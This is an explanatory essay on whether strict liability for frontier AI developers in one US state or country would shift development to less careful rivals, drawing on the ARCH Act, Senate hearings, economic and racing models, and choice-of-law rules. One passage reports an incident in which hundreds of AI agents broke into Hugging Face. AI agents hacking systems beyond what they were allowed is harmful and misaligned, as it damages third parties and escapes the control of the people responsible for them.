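# Would Strict Liability for AI in One Jurisdiction Drive Development Elsewhere?

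## The objection and the claims it depends on

In most injury cases, the injured person can collect only by proving negligence, meaning that the other side failed to take reasonable care. For a few activities, the law imposes strict liability instead, so whoever causes the harm pays for it even if they were careful. Some legal scholars and advocacy groups want strict liability for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics answer that if one state or country adopts it alone, AI development will shift toward places or firms that take less care, leaving everyone at greater risk, including that jurisdiction's own residents.

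### How strict liability differs from negligence

Blasting is the usual example of strict liability. Suppose a contractor using dynamite to clear rock warns the neighbours, lays heavy mats over the charges and follows every recognised practice, but a stone still goes through someone's roof. Under negligence the homeowner recovers nothing because the contractor took reasonable care, but under strict liability the contractor must pay for the roof. American courts apply strict liability to blasting because they class it as an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning that reasonable care cannot remove its grave risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil puts keeping a pet tiger in the same class and argues that courts should add frontier AI development to it.

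The liability rule changes what a careful contractor does. Suppose careful blasting still causes $20,000 of damage on an average job, while breaking the rock by machine would cost her $12,000 more and cause no damage. Under negligence she doesn't pay for the damage, so she blasts. Under strict liability she would have to pay for it, so using the machine saves her $8,000.

A court applying negligence could in principle ask whether she should have blasted at all, but courts rarely go that far. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed so heavy a vehicle or had to make the trip. An analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicts that courts in AI cases would likewise check whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether building that kind of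 system was reasonable given how little anyone knows about controlling it. On Weil's account, a developer that runs the standard tests before release would probably owe nothing if someone then got around the model's safeguards and used it for a massive internet scam, even if its own engineers had doubted that the safeguards would hold.

Strict liability therefore raises the cost of the activity even when developers are careful. Weil wants this, and expects development to slow only where the expected damages approach the benefits. The objection starts from the possibility that developers who can't avoid the cost by being careful will try to avoid it by operating elsewhere.

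### One proposal: the ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a model bill for US state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It covers companies that develop, maintain or control a frontier model and have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The draft puts the 10^26 figure in square brackets so that each legislature can set its own threshold. A parent company also counts as a developer if it has day-to-day managerial authority over the AI work, but a passive investor does not.

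The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- 100 or more deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people, in one event or cumulatively over twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage over twelve months

Above those thresholds, the developer is liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", and it cannot argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim may collect the full amount from any of them, leaving the developers to divide it among themselves. A developer that releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are published, is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that result from anyone's use of it. The Act imposes no liability on cloud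 providers, end users, universities, or businesses that only run or resell a model, though other law still applies to them.

The bill declares frontier development abnormally dangerous, so claimants don't have to argue the point in court, where they might well lose. Opponents argue that blasting and wild animals got that label after undisputed injuries, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of the bill, defends strict liability partly on the ground that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the records of its design, training and safety decisions.

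Two features of the draft Act affect how much reason developers would have to leave. First, a developer whose models never cause a catastrophe pays no damages, only for insurance and extra precautions. If its managers put the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster at one in a thousand, the expected damages are $10 million a year, and managers who think the chance is smaller will have less reason to leave. Second, the Act exempts developers that stay under its computing threshold, so some of the rivals it doesn't cover may be in the same jurisdiction.

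Other strict-liability proposals focus less on catastrophe and are closer to ordinary product law, where a claimant must usually show that the product was defective. The AI LEAD Act would allow product-liability suits against AI developers under federal law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would allow negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims against developers for harms ranging from property damage to psychological anguish. Neither proposal is law. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law in mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the November elections.

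### The objection in the Senate

Senators raised the worry about foreign rivals on 30 September 2026, at a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The hearing was partly a response to a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, argued that companies should pay when their products do serious damage. Two of his fellow Republicans raised competition with China. MeriTalk reported that Joni Ernst acknowledged concerns about AI but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China", and that Rick Scott repeatedly said the United States had to remain competitive.

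Neither senator was responding to a strict-liability bill. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability", but he himself spoke of products that are faulty or that a company makes "in a reckless kind of way". The bill he then announced with Senator Chris Murphy also requires fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. So people appeal to China when opposing liability in general, and they seldom ask whether a strict rule would be worse in this respect than a negligence rule.

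RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece published the next day, joined the two ideas by warning that heavy liability would chill development during a "cyber-arms race" with China. It also objected on principle that the hacker should pay, not the toolmaker. That objection to developer liability applies whether or not other countries adopt the same rule.

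Ernst, Scott and RedState fear losing a race. That complaint is narrower than the one this section began with, because a country could lose ground commercially without becoming less safe. A critic needs further claims to conclude that the rule raises risk.

### Four claims

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. **The rule costs some developers more than others.** If every company that serves the same customers faces the same expected bill, none of them gains by moving and none gains an edge by competing from outside.
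2. **Activity shifts because of that difference.** A cost gap can be real and still too small to change where anyone works or whose model anyone buys. The leakage rate measures the shift: it is the share of the activity lost by developers under the rule that reappears with developers outside it.
3. **The activity shifts to people who take less care.** If the newcomers are as careful as the companies they replace, the shift changes who earns the money and leaves the risk where it was.
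4. **The resulting harm still reaches the jurisdiction that acted.** If it does not, the jurisdiction has sent danger abroad, which may be a wrong done to others, but it has not made its own residents less safe.

Even when all four claims hold, whether total harm rises depends on the size of the effects. In an invented example, developers do 100 units of work, each with one unit of expected harm. A strict rule cuts their work to 90 units and makes each unit 10 percent safer, so they now cause 81 units of harm. Six of the ten lost units reappear outside the rule, a leakage rate of 60 percent. Total harm returns to 100 only if the outsiders cause about 3.2 times as much harm per unit of work as the original developers did before the rule. If the rule had prompted no extra care at home, the break-even ratio would have been about 1.7. A critic can fairly reply that catastrophic risk is not spread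 evenly over units of work, and that one reckless release by one outsider could outweigh the reduction in harm at home, but that reply depends almost entirely on how careless the outsiders are.

The claim that costs are unequal is also in tension with the claim that harm comes back. Under a harm-based rule, which applies because the harm happened in the jurisdiction, an outside developer whose model injures residents owes damages on the same terms as a local one. The more likely the harm is to return, the more likely the outside developer is to fall under the rule, and the smaller the cost difference that was supposed to drive development elsewhere. Both claims can hold only if the outside developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay or that the damages cannot be collected from it. An activity-based rule, which applies because the model was developed in the jurisdiction, avoids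 this tension because it burdens local developers wherever their models do damage and does not apply to outside developers. The ARCH Act is harm-based, since it applies where the harm occurs or the model is available.

### Three kinds of shift, and two kinds of lawmaker

People who say that liability will "drive AI away" may mean any of three things. One is relocation, in which a developer moves its legal home, staff or computing to escape the rule. This works under an activity-based rule. Under a harm-based rule, a company that moves to another state but keeps selling in the first gains little protection unless it also puts its assets out of reach of a judgment.

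Displacement can happen without any developer moving. Developers under the rule raise prices or delay releases, and customers switch to rivals who are not under it. The argument about China at the hearing concerns displacement, and if the rule is harm-based, the argument depends on those rivals being able to ignore judgments against them.

Withdrawal occurs when a developer stops offering its models in the jurisdiction, so residents lose access to them. Whether they also become less safe depends on what they use instead and on whether the models can still harm them from outside, for example through a cyberattack launched elsewhere.

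The strength of the objection also depends on whether a US state or a country adopts the rule. Leaving a single US state is cheap compared with moving abroad, since a company can keep its staff, customers and currency. But it also keeps its engineers and safety practices, so the claim that activity goes to less careful people looks weak for that kind of move. A country acting alone is harder to leave, but it has to worry about foreign rivals whose care its regulators cannot easily inspect and whose assets may be beyond the reach of its courts. A state faces those same foreign firms with fewer tools, since it has no customs border or foreign policy.

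### The first reply: liability follows the harm

An early exchange on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, contained the main reply. It began with a post by Cecil Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI, and a co-author, who argued against strict liability for advanced AI while the European Union's fault-based AI Liability Directive was still a draft. Most of the post concerned fairness and poor analogies. The authors brought up competition when forecasting whether strict liability would be politically adopted. They put the chance below 15 percent, partly because the United States and China were racing to lead in AI, and pointed to British worries that too much responsibility might discourage developers. They preferred a negligence rule that would require developers to prove they had taken care.

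A commenter replied that the law of the country where the harm happens would presumably govern. A Chinese company that wants to make a lot of money has to operate in the United States and Europe and must answer for harm there, so a rule about harm in the United States should affect American and Chinese firms about equally. The commenter conceded that this would not hold if American courts let people injured in China sue under the stricter American standard. American firms would then face that standard in China, but their Chinese competitors would not, because American courts generally could not reach them for harm done outside the United States.

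Abungu granted the point about complying everywhere but stood by the British example. He wrote that governments want the companies' offices in their countries and clearly fear that some liability rules would deter them. The commenter answered that this fear makes sense only if a local office exposes a firm to more liability than it would face from elsewhere, and that under a harm-based rule it does not. A firm could still leave the market, but the commenter thought abandoning the United States or the European Union would be a massive cost for any AI company.

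The reply depends on countries enforcing each other's judgments, and the commenter also admitted to not being up to date on which ones do. Weil, who favours strict liability, has the same reservation. He accepts that a strong rule might cause developers to relocate, and says that liability to victims in strict countries dampens this risk only "somewhat", because a foreign developer without substantial assets in the victim's country may never pay. Victims of cyberattacks already face this problem. He first proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments, and he suspects that stronger coordination may also be necessary.

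## What economic models say about liability imposed by one jurisdiction

A small invented example shows how much a developer could save by leaving under a harm-based rule and under an activity-based one.

### What a developer saves by moving

Suppose a developer's models cause $100 million of expected harm a year, $20 million of it in a state that adopts strict liability and $80 million elsewhere. Victims outside the state must prove negligence and recover 30 percent of their losses on average. Residents of the state also recovered 30 percent before the rule, so the developer used to pay $30 million a year.

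Under a harm-based rule, the developer's liability rises to $44 million, which is the full $20 million of harm inside the state plus 30 percent of the $80 million outside it. The developer owes this wherever it is based, so moving its headquarters saves nothing. Under an activity-based rule, it pays the full $100 million while it stays, because the state's law then covers harm that the developer's models cause anywhere. If it leaves, it goes back to paying $30 million, and saving $70 million a year is a strong reason to go.

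The harm-based rule gives developers much less reason to be careful than the activity-based rule gives those who stay. A developer that pays 44 cents for each dollar of harm will spend $1 million on a precaution only if it prevents about $2.3 million of harm, down from $3.3 million before the rule. Under the activity-based rule, any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs is worth buying.

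The weakness shrinks as the jurisdiction grows. If $60 million of the harm fell inside the jurisdiction, the developer would pay $72 million under a harm-based rule, wherever it was based. A large country acting alone can therefore use such a rule to induce more care than a small state can, without giving developers more reason to move.

This assumes that victims can collect. If the developer moves abroad and leaves no assets that the state's courts can seize, it pays only the $24 million it owes elsewhere. It then saves $20 million a year, minus any sales it loses by keeping its assets out of the courts' reach.

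### What happens when customers switch

Displacement needs a different calculation, because nobody moves and the question is who ends up doing the work. Four quantities matter:

- *a* is the cut in risk per unit of activity that liability induces at home
- *d* is the share of home activity lost
- *L* is the leakage rate
- *k* is the rivals' risk per unit, divided by the home developers' risk per unit before the rule

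Set home activity and its risk per unit both at 1 before the rule, so total risk starts at 1. Afterwards home developers do (1 − *d*) units of work at a risk of (1 − *a*) each. Rivals pick up *L*·*d* units at a risk of *k* each. Total risk is now (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *L*·*d*·*k*, and it is higher than before only if

*L*·*d*·*k* > *a* + (1 − *a*)·*d*

The effect of one jurisdiction's liability on total risk depends on whether the risk that reappears with rivals is larger than the risk that disappears at home. Risk at home falls partly because developers take more care and partly because some of the work has stopped.

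Suppose liability makes home developers 20 percent safer per unit of activity and reduces their activity by 10 percent, and 80 percent of the lost activity reappears elsewhere. Home risk falls by 28 percent, and rivals take on 8 percent of the original activity, so total risk rises only if rivals are more than 3.5 times as dangerous per unit as home developers were before the rule. If liability instead makes home developers only 5 percent safer and reduces their activity by 20 percent, all of which reappears elsewhere, home risk falls by 24 percent and rivals take on 20 percent of the original activity. Total risk then rises if rivals are more than 1.2 times as dangerous.

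If the rule made nobody safer, *a* would be zero and the condition would reduce to *k* > 1/*L*. The leakage rate can't exceed 1 when rivals only replace lost work, so displacement alone raises risk only if the rivals are more dangerous than the home developers were before the rule. How far *k* must exceed 1/*L* depends on how *a* compares with *d*. A critic who expects a heavy loss of business and hardly any gain in care needs to show little more about the rivals than that *k* exceeds 1/*L*.

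A harm-based rule that courts can enforce against outside developers gives customers little reason to switch. It may also make those developers more careful in their existing business, a benefit that the formula does not count. If the courts cannot collect from outside developers, the home developer in the first example has a cost disadvantage of $20 million a year, compared with $70 million under an activity-based rule. For a company with $2 billion of sales, those amounts are 1 percent and 3.5 percent of sales. The nearest evidence on how many customers would leave over a gap of that size comes from studies of liability in other industries.

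### Why a strict rule cuts activity as well as risk

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) sets out the theory that connects liability to both *a* and *d*, using the example of taxi drivers who sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing to the people they still hit, so competition keeps fares down to the cost of running a taxi. Passengers take too many rides, and more pedestrians get hurt than if fares covered the cost of accidents. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident and raise their fares to match, so people ride less.

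In Shavell's model, all taxis operate under the same liability rule. If one town applied strict liability only to the firms it licensed, passengers could phone a cheaper firm from the next town, and pedestrians would face nearly as many taxis as before. Shavell's case for strict liability applies to a town acting alone only if visiting firms are also strictly liable for the people they hit there.

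Shavell also explains why customers would not push the rivals to be careful. When the victims are a firm's own customers and know how risky it is, they avoid dangerous sellers whatever the liability rule. This does not protect strangers, because a business that switches to a cheaper, less careful AI developer does not bear the loss if someone uses the model to hack a hospital.

### Developers that cannot pay

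*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines cases where the harm exceeds the injurer's assets. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. Such people therefore take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

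Both mistakes arise under strict liability and under negligence, but the shortfall in care is worse under strict liability. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $3 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to take it. If the developer has only $200 million, then under strict liability the precaution saves it 1 percent of $200 million, or $2 million, so it won't take the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes its liability altogether and saves it 2 percent of $200 million, or $4 million, so it will. In this example, a developer takes the precaution under negligence if it has more than $150 million, but under strict liability only if it has more than $300 million.

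This is a valid argument against strict liability, but it assumes the court knows the precaution was the right one and would find the developer at fault for skipping it. Weil and the Institute for Law & AI both doubt that courts would look beyond standard practice in AI cases. If they are right, a developer could skip an unusual precaution and still be judged careful.

A rich foreign developer with no assets within the court's reach has the same incentives under strict liability as a poor one. In Shavell's model, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care under strict liability. A real company has other reasons to take care, such as its reputation and its own government's rules, but another jurisdiction's liability for harm gives it no additional reason.

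The home developers may also be judgment-proof. A company worth $50 billion that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe creates $1 billion of expected harm a year and expects to pay at most $50 million of it. So for the worst disasters both *a* and *d* are small, and the rule drives little activity away and does little to make the remaining activity safer.

One remedy is to require developers to insure. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads injurers to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot, injurers take no care, because it would not lower their premiums. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues for a mandate covering only catastrophic risks at a few major AI developers, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own.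 Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and so has an interest in the answer.

Requiring insurance worsens the displacement problem for a jurisdiction acting alone. In the example above, a full-cover mandate would raise the company's expected cost from $50 million to about $1 billion a year. The company might take far more care, but rivals outside the mandate would have a far larger advantage. Ensuring that home developers can pay damages raises both *a* and *d*, and the break-even formula shows which matters more.

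### Racing

The formula treats rivals' behaviour as given, but rivals might respond to what the home developers do. The objection in the Senate was about that kind of contest.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

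Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *s*·*e* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. With *n* teams, it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*e*·*n*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety.

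With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each team settles at a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include liability, but it is easy to add. Suppose there are two teams and only the home team is liable, losing an extra quarter of the value of winning if its own AI causes the disaster. Solving the no-information game again, with *μ* = 1 and full enmity, gives the following results.

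| Situation | Home team's safety | Rival's safety | Home team wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Home team liable, rival adjusts | 0.67 | 0.60 | 44% | 37% |
| Home team liable, rival stays at 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 38% | 45% |
| No liability, rival takes no precautions | 0.33 | 0 | 22% | 92.6% |
| Home team liable, rival takes no precautions | 0.47 | 0 | 14% | 93.4% |

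The liable team loses more races, as the critics predict, yet the chance of disaster falls. The rival also becomes safer, because it now expects to win more often and so has more to lose by cutting corners. Liability raises the chance of disaster only when the rival never takes precautions under any circumstances, and then by less than one percentage point. That agrees with the break-even formula, in which displacement is harmful only when the rivals are much more dangerous than the liable developers. This is a toy model, but its results count against the idea that holding back in a race must always make things worse.

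People may not behave like the teams in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports that human players in a simplified race became more likely to choose the unsafe option when they fell behind or when a competitor had just acted unsafely. Their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices once the analysis accounted for the history of the race. A home developer slowed by liability may therefore feel pressure to take chances, which would make *a* smaller. But the evolutionary model fitted to the experiment favoured unconditional recklessness when the private cost of risk was low and shifted toward conditional safety when it was high, and liability raises that cost.

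### Recent models of one-sided restraint

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 model the race in more detail. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. It covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts in every field. When the labs race, they put half their computing power into research, take 18 months to get from the first AI to the second, and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so Gan's results are useful for comparing policies but little help in estimating the actual danger.

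Each lab in this model considers only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If each lab considered all of it, research would fall from 50 percent of computing power to 3.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent. That scenario is the closest the model comes to strict liability for every lab. The risk stays that high because the labs still compete for customers and market leadership. A common rule setting the best shared speed for all three labs would lower it to 6 percent.

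When one lab alone adopts the slow speed that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut research from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the industry gets about 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would achieve. Rivals' responses to a small slowdown are harder to predict. Gan finds that they also slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is small.

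Gan also shows how labs could undo part of the benefit of extra care. When a rule makes every lab raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs put the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 percent to about 54 percent. A safety improvement measured on one model would overstate *a* if it also led the company to move faster.

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), models the case that worries the senators, in which a leading country has a rival six months behind that never slows down. The rival initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy and takes twelve months to catch up. The break-even formula omits this effect, which weakens the objection because slowing home developers also slows anyone who learns from them.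 Safety methods can spread in the same way. Trout gives such spillovers as one reason developers spend too little on safety research, since competitors benefit without paying. If liability led to more of that research, the rivals' *k* could fall as well.

The result depends heavily on what the leader does and when. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent for a pause by both. But a ceiling on the risk the leader may run each month raises it to 97 percent, although without a rival the same ceiling would cut the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late, when its systems are most dangerous, and the rival catches up with equally dangerous systems and less safety knowledge.

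Strict liability probably resembles the ceiling more than the early pause. A developer's expected liability grows with the danger of its models, so its reason to slow down is strongest near the end, unless its managers look ahead and invest in safety early. That is the most serious modelling result against a country acting alone, but it assumes that the rival never slows and that the danger ends for both countries as soon as either finishes. Gan tests the second assumption on a different policy, a 24-month pause by both countries. The chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the first arrival ends the danger and 79 percent if the rival's danger continues until it finishes too. Because the results depend so heavily on an assumption nobody can check, they are a poor basis for adopting or rejecting a law.

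*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about timing. A pause exposes people to the existing model for longer but gives safety research time to improve later ones. In the paper's scenario, a twelve-month pause lowers total risk if it starts before about month 13 and raises it if it starts later. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the lab makes up part of the lost time afterwards.

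Two other papers bear on whether liability would change how developers race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hit everyone equally, whoever caused it. Waiting offers no protection, so players race even when the expected outcome is negative, and a greater risk makes that more likely. Damages would fall only on the developer that caused the harm, so a developer within a court's reach could at least avoid paying them by holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced, profit-seeking firms both pause when their systems are slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, and both race when their systems are far ahead of it. The paper notes that pausing would be easier to sustain if the firms bore any of society's losses. Liability in one jurisdiction would put some of those losses on the firms it can reach.

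### What the models cannot settle

The equations don't give a value for the rivals' *k*, and an average can hide a small share of very dangerous work. Suppose 99 percent of the displaced work goes to companies as careful as the home developers were, while 1 percent goes to a release 500 times as dangerous per unit. The average *k* is then about 6, well above the 3.5 in the first displacement example. The likelihood of such a release depends on how close behind and how careful particular foreign developers are, and may depend on a single company.

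Expected values are also hard to use for the most extreme disasters. A disaster that kills most people leaves nobody to sue, so liability for it has to work through insurance or penalties for smaller accidents that reveal the same fault. Deterring smaller disasters might not deter the largest one. The formula also gives every unit of risk the same weight, but a government may reasonably accept more ordinary accidents in return for a smaller chance of an irreversible one.

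The race models leave out some commercial factors. In Gan's model of competing companies, labs pay no damages and their payoffs exclude customer spending, so the model cannot show how many customers would leave a developer that raised its prices. *d* and *L* have to be estimated from what companies and customers do when one jurisdiction tightens its law.

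## Whose law governs a harm that crosses a border

In the calculations so far, a legislature simply picked a harm-based or an activity-based rule. But when a model trained in one place injures people in another, a judge must first use choice-of-law rules to decide which place's liability law applies. Most of these rules favour the law of the place where people were hurt, so a developer has little to gain by moving.

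Suppose a company trains a model in a state where victims must prove negligence. A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers in a second state, which has adopted strict liability, and patients die. The company took reasonable care, so the families can recover damages from it only if the second state's law applies.

### The place-of-injury rule

American courts once applied the law of the state where the last event needed for liability happened. For a bodily injury, that is the state where the harmful force acts on the body. This rule appears in the *1st Restatement of the Conflict of Laws on Torts*, one of the influential summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The same state's law decides whether a person must pay only if he was negligent or however careful he was, so the families in the example would win.

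A state hoping to attract developers might try to use an exception to the old rule. A person who did what his own state's law required, or who exercised a privilege that it gave him, was not liable for the results in another state. An ordinary negligence rule probably doesn't create such a privilege. A comment in the second Restatement explains that a careful driver who hits a pedestrian escapes liability because the general rule requires fault, not because he had a privilege. But a statute expressly entitling developers to release any model that passes certain tests might count, and a court following the old rule could then excuse them for deaths in another state.

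### The most significant relationship

The American Law Institute's *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement* explains why the drafters gave up the place-of-injury rule. The injury sometimes happened in a state that had little to do with the people involved, and wrongs such as fraud and defamation often had no clear place of injury, or had several. The second Restatement therefore tells courts to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the event and the parties. Around 2000, twenty-one states followed it in injury cases, eleven still used the place-of-injury rule, and most of the rest used other methods of weighing the states' connections and interests.

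Section 145 lists the connections that matter:

- where the injury happened
- where the conduct that caused it happened
- where the parties live or do business
- where any relationship between them is centred

Section 6 lists the considerations for weighing those connections, including the policies of each interested state, the parties' justified expectations, and predictability. The American Law Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022) for a third Restatement describes this as a two-step method, in which a court first identifies the states with a connection and then uses section 6 to choose between them. Under section 146, the law of the state of injury governs personal injuries unless another state has a more significant relationship to the particular issue.

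In the hospital example, the deaths and the victims' homes are in the strict state, while the training and the company's headquarters are in the negligence state. The victims and the company had no relationship. The negligence state has an interest in protecting careful companies from damages, and the strict state has an interest in compensating these families. These considerations are fairly even, so the starting point in section 146 probably decides the case for the families. Section 157 also favors them, because under it the law of the place of injury will usually set the standard of care.

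Choosing the governing law is harder when a disaster spreads over many states. If a computer worm damages hospitals in forty states, the AI company being sued could face forty different laws. A judge who wanted to apply a single law might choose that of the state where the company trained and released the model, because it is the only place all the claims have in common. If that state had strict liability, its law would then work like an activity-based rule, although no legislature had chosen one. The second Restatement makes this choice unlikely for deaths and injuries, but it does not rule it out.

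Section 187 lets the parties to a contract choose the law that governs it, unless their choice would violate a fundamental policy of a state with a materially greater interest. A developer can therefore write its preferred law into its terms of service for customers, though the hospital's patients never agreed to those terms.

### The European rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, gives courts in every member state except Denmark common rules for choosing the governing law. Article 4 applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the event that caused it took place. If the victim and the defendant both live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court may depart from either rule when the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. The regulation expressly covers strict liability, and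 its preamble presents the place-of-damage rule as a fair balance between victim and defendant. The rule applies even when it leads to the law of a country outside the Union, and each US state counts as a separate country.

If a model trained in Texas shuts down a hospital in Lyon, a French court would apply French law. If a German company's model shuts down one in Nairobi, a German court would apply Kenyan law. Germany could therefore adopt strict liability without exposing the company to that rule for deaths in Kenya.

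Article 5 has separate rules for products, which would matter if a court treated a model as one. They begin with the law of the country where the victim lives, provided the product was marketed there. The developer's home law applies instead if the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen that its product, or a similar one, would be marketed in the country whose law would otherwise govern. A company that publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download would struggle to show that it couldn't have foreseen this.

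Article 7 lets victims of environmental damage choose between the law of the place where the damage occurred and the law of the place where the event that caused it occurred. The preamble bases this choice on the principle that the polluter should pay. If Germany adopted strict liability for AI, and a model developed and run there caused a chemical plant in a neighbouring country to poison a river, the victims could probably choose German law. If the developer were from a laxer country, they could also choose its home law, but they would have no reason to. For this kind of harm, then, developers in a strict country would be subject to their home rule even when the damage occurred abroad, while their rivals in laxer countries would not.

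| Choice-of-law rule | Trained under negligence, harm under strict liability | Trained under strict liability, harm under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Place of injury | Strict liability | Negligence |
| Most significant relationship | Usually strict liability | Usually negligence |
| Rome II | Strict liability | Negligence, unless victims of environmental damage choose the other law |

The table supports the reply that liability follows the harm, as long as a court can reach the developer's assets. It also shows that a strict liability rule doesn't usually apply to a developer's models in other countries unless a statute provides otherwise.

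### How far a federal statute reaches

Courts presume that Congress legislates only for conduct inside the United States. In the Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment had won about $96 million from a group of foreign companies that sold products under its trademarks, mostly in Europe. The Court held that the trademark provisions covered only infringing use inside the United States.

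The Court applied a two-step test that it had developed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities fraud case, and *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A judge first asks whether Congress clearly and affirmatively said that the provision applies to foreign conduct. A general reference to foreign commerce isn't clear enough. If Congress didn't say so, the judge identifies the provision's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

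A badly drafted federal strict-liability law could fail this test and strengthen the critics' case. Suppose Congress made developers strictly liable for "harm caused by developing a frontier model" and said nothing about foreign developers. A court might decide that the relevant conduct is development. The statute would then cover a model trained in San Francisco that killed people in Chicago, but not one trained in Shanghai that did the same. Congress would have accidentally passed an activity-based rule and given domestic developers a reason to leave. A court might instead focus on the harm in Chicago, but *Abitron* makes that risky to rely on, because the Court there looked to where the infringing use occurred rather than where customers were likely to be confused.

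Congress can avoid the problem by stating that the law covers harm in the United States wherever the developer trained the model. It should say so for both the duty and the right to sue, because the Supreme Court treated the two separately in *RJR Nabisco*. The Court held that two of the racketeering statute's prohibitions reached some conduct abroad, but it required private plaintiffs to prove an injury inside the United States.

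### How far a state statute reaches

That presumption applies to federal statutes. State laws face constitutional limits, and critics of state AI laws often cite the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit that has weakened. Under this doctrine, courts read the clause that gives Congress power over trade between the states as also restricting state laws when Congress has not acted.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law against selling meat from pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farms in other states. The producers argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law that in practice controls business elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that many state laws have that effect, including tort laws, which govern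 liability for injuries. The Regulatory Review's *For Now, Court Is Cool with California in Charge* (2023) notes that every justice, including the four dissenters, rejected the near-automatic ban the producers proposed.

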